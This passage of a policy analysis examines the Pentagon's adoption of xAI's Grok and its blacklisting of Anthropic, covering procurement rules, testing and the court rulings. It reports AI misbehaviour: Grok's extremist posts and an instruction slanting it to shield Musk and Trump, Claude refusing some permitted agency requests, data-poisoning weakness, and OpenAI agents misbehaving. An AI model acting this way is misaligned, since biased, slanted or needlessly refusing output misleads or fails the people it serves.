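His testimony to Congress a month earlier is another reason for caution. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on May 14 that Maven and a companion data system had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He did not mention Grok in that testimony, but he singled it out in a sworn statement in June, when the government was trying to protect xAI's power supply. The June statement may be entirely accurate, but he wrote it to help win a case.

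The number of targets struck in 96 hours measures speed, and a system that fast could still choose some targets badly. In the passages that news outlets quoted, Stanley gave no error rate, described no testing of Grok, and identified none of the targets. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them schoolchildren, by Middle East Eye's count. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on March 12 whether AI had helped select the school as a target. Stanley's statement neither connects Grok to that strike nor rules out a connection.

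The declaration also complicates the Pentagon's assurance about vendor lock. Stanley told the court that limits on xAI's energy or computing capacity would "severely" affect many tools that military and civilian staff use. Some of that risk may be unavoidable in a war, when every supplier's computers could be busy at once. Even so, by June 2026 the Pentagon was describing the kind of dependence on xAI that Warren had warned about and that the Pentagon promised in August to avoid.

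## Should a vendor's conduct count in a defense award?

The Democrats' letters assumed that before giving a company military work, the Pentagon should consider the company's conduct, including what its products have done in public use and how it has dealt with failures. Federal purchasing rules support that assumption for ordinary contracts, but they probably left the Pentagon free to ignore xAI's record.

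### What the rules required

The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows a contracting officer to award a contract only to a company the officer has found "responsible". Its long-standing criteria require the company to have enough money, skill and equipment for the work, and a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics.

This test would have been of limited help to Warren. Performance mostly means how a company carried out earlier contracts, and an officer traditionally could not reject a newcomer just for having none. That weakens her complaint about xAI's lack of a track record. Integrity cases usually involve fraud, bribery or false statements. Grok's praise of Hitler was a product failure, and an officer would have had to stretch the idea of business ethics to cover it.

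The test probably did not bind the Pentagon, because the xAI award was most likely an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the regulation. An official negotiating such an agreement can still ask about a company's conduct, and a careful official would, but does not have to make a formal finding that the company is responsible. Warren's complaint is therefore better understood as a criticism of the Pentagon's judgment than as a claim that it broke a rule.

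Later in July 2025, Trump set a standard that looks better suited to Grok. His executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), "truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical and scientific accuracy first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers.

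Grok had a poor record on historical accuracy and political neutrality. It cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, and in February 2025 someone at xAI deliberately gave it an instruction that shielded Musk and Trump. But both incidents happened before the order and involved models older than Grok 4.

The order turned out to be milder than its title. On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it, in guidance that bans no particular model. Agencies must instead get certain material from the vendor:

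- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model's training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

They may also ask for the results of bias tests and details of safety filters. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

National security systems, which include those for intelligence, for commanding forces and for weapons, are exempt. The legal definition appears in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Grok's targeting work in Maven plainly qualifies. Its work on GenAI.mil may not, since the Pentagon's examples, such as market research for purchasing staff, look like ordinary office tasks. Agencies had until March 11, 2026,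 to update their purchasing policies, and Grok reached GenAI.mil at the end of August. Warren could fairly ask whether the Pentagon collected xAI's documents before then.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, goes further and argues that Grok fails the government's standards altogether. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026), by the group's Big Tech accountability advocate, relies partly on two earlier budget office memos that tell agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks. Technical experts and civil society groups had already warned the White House that Grok's protections fell below the industry's norms. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told senators that models that were not truth-seeking would face "pretty harsh" consequences. According to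 Branch, neither he nor anyone else in the administration clearly explained why Grok met that standard.

Branch's best example is the Energy Department's trial of Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where staff work on nuclear weapons safety. The department's own inventory listed its testing and impact assessment as "in-progress" while people were already using the model. But they used it to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents, and it is debatable whether those tasks count as high-impact.

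Much of the rest of his case concerns the sexualized images Grok made of women and children. These were among its worst failures, but they have little to do with truthfulness or political neutrality, and the December guidance covers image generators only "where practicable". His argument is also stronger against civilian agencies than against Hegseth because of the exception for national security systems.

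### Grok on X and Grok in government

How much the July posts should have counted against Grok for Government depends on how much that product shares with the chatbot on X. xAI has published little about the overlap, but Anthropic's lawsuit produced a detailed description of how one company's government product differs from its public one.

The commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, has three layers of protection: training that shapes what the model will do, separate software that monitors for harmful requests and can intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. The Pentagon uses dedicated models called Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records risk scores but cannot intervene. The Pentagon's usage policy also permits more, including offensive cyber operations.

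The behavior of a public model can be a poor guide to how a version tailored for an agency would behave. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem.

If xAI tailors its government products in a similar way, its lawyer's claim that the July fault was confined to X is more plausible. But Stanley described the military's Grok as a version of xAI's commercial products, which suggests that the two have a lot in common.

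The lawsuit also shows that the Pentagon can check a model before approving it. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model's security and try it on prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing the results with baseline models and people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once installed, the model stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. An update requires training a new model, which must then pass the tests.

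If the Pentagon tests Grok the way it tests Claude, Friedman's group had less reason to fear a sudden change by Musk than its members thought. The department could have said so without revealing secrets, since its lawyers relied in open court on a description of how it tests Claude.

Secondhand accounts of official reviews of Grok are less reassuring. In her letter of March 15, 2026, Warren cited three claims from a February 27 Wall Street Journal report. According to the Journal, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, had secretly reviewed Grok and found "particular security concerns" that other models did not have. The Journal also reported that the GSA had raised concerns, and that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety, then stepped down, partly because he thought safety had become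 "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI.

The NSA's reported finding matters most, because the agency compared Grok with other models, which Warren had not been able to do. The finding would also hold even if xAI is right that a faulty update caused the July posts, since a model can be polite and still be easy to attack. But the passages Warren quotes do not specify the version of Grok, the tests or how serious the problem was, and xAI may have fixed the problem before Grok went onto classified networks.

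The former official's warnings carry weight because his job was to judge such risks. But they are one side of an internal disagreement, and he was unhappy with the department's whole approach to AI, not just Grok.

The GSA's position is less clear. In 2025 it found that Grok 4 met its guidelines, and Branch notes that agencies can get Grok through a low-cost agreement. If GSA staff later had doubts, the reason may be that the model changed or the tests became harder. The 2025 finding gives some support to the Pentagon's choice, but the GSA buys software for civilian offices and was not testing whether Grok could help select targets.

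The July posts were a good reason for the Pentagon to test Grok closely, but not enough on their own to reject it, since nobody has shown that the government version has the same fault. The reported reviews would be a better basis for a decision if the government released even a summary of them.

### How the Pentagon treated Anthropic

The Pentagon did penalize Anthropic, another of its four frontier AI vendors, over its conduct. In fall 2025, the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

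On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

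Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Vincent (2026) writes in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that the government normally reserves this designation for foreign adversaries.

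Hegseth made the designation under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

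According to Lin, this left only "trust" to set Anthropic apart, and the government tied its distrust to the company's public criticism. She held that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

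The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. He reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions.

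Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her objection that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

The judges split partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because they saw the facts differently. Lin found that the two limits in dispute existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas put more weight on what Anthropic trains Claude to refuse. Both could be right about how Claude works, but Lin's point bears more directly on this dispute, which was about the contract.

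Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed its own panels after they sided with the executive branch. Lin's ruling was still in force when the appeals court decided against Anthropic.

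### Whether the standard was even

The Pentagon's worries about Anthropic apply at least as well to xAI. Michael's memo warned that an AI model could contain hidden biases and that its maker could change its behavior during a war. Grok's behavior on X changed abruptly in May 2025 and again in July. Two descriptions of Claude from the hearing also fit Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said Claude might still be "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

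Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The objection is serious, since a commander may well worry more about a model that stops working mid-operation than about one that is sometimes offensive. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, so this worry did not arise with Grok.

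That is a coherent reason to prefer xAI to Anthropic, but it does not explain why the Pentagon wrote a formal risk memo about Anthropic and has published no assessment of xAI. Michael's memo also counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against it, which undercuts any suggestion that a vendor's behavior is irrelevant to its fitness for military work.

Warren objected to Anthropic's designation in a letter to Hegseth on March 23, 2026, eight days after she had written to him about Grok's security. She had asked Hegseth to explain why he chose xAI and to show that he had tested Grok, while Hegseth had shut Anthropic out and tried to cut it off from other contractors. This difference weakens the objection that she wanted the Pentagon to judge xAI by its conduct and then complained when it judged Anthropic the same way.

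The two companies' conduct also differed in kind. Grok's posts and its reported weakness to data poisoning are evidence about how a product behaves, unlike Anthropic's public criticism. Anthropic's limits on use were contract terms that the Pentagon knew about and could turn down by buying from someone else.

Warren's position is easier to challenge where it concerns Musk. If the government may not punish Anthropic for what its leaders say, it may not punish xAI for Musk's opinions either. Her complaint that he had invited users to supply politically incorrect facts comes close to seeking such punishment. It is fair as an objection to what went into Grok's training, but would not be fair as an objection to his politics. Her questions about his government job do not raise this problem, because they concern whether the award was honest.

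An even standard would also have to cover OpenAI. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases are arguably more relevant to the 2025 awards than Grok's posts, because those awards were for building agents. But OpenAI published the cases itself, and a buyer that simply counted incidents would favor companies that don't disclose theirs.

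It would be more useful to ask how each vendor found its faults, how openly it explained them and whether its repairs lasted. xAI would get some credit for its detailed answer to the House members and for releasing data about its X bot. It would lose some because this was the third time in six months that it had blamed Grok's behavior on a change its leaders had not intended.
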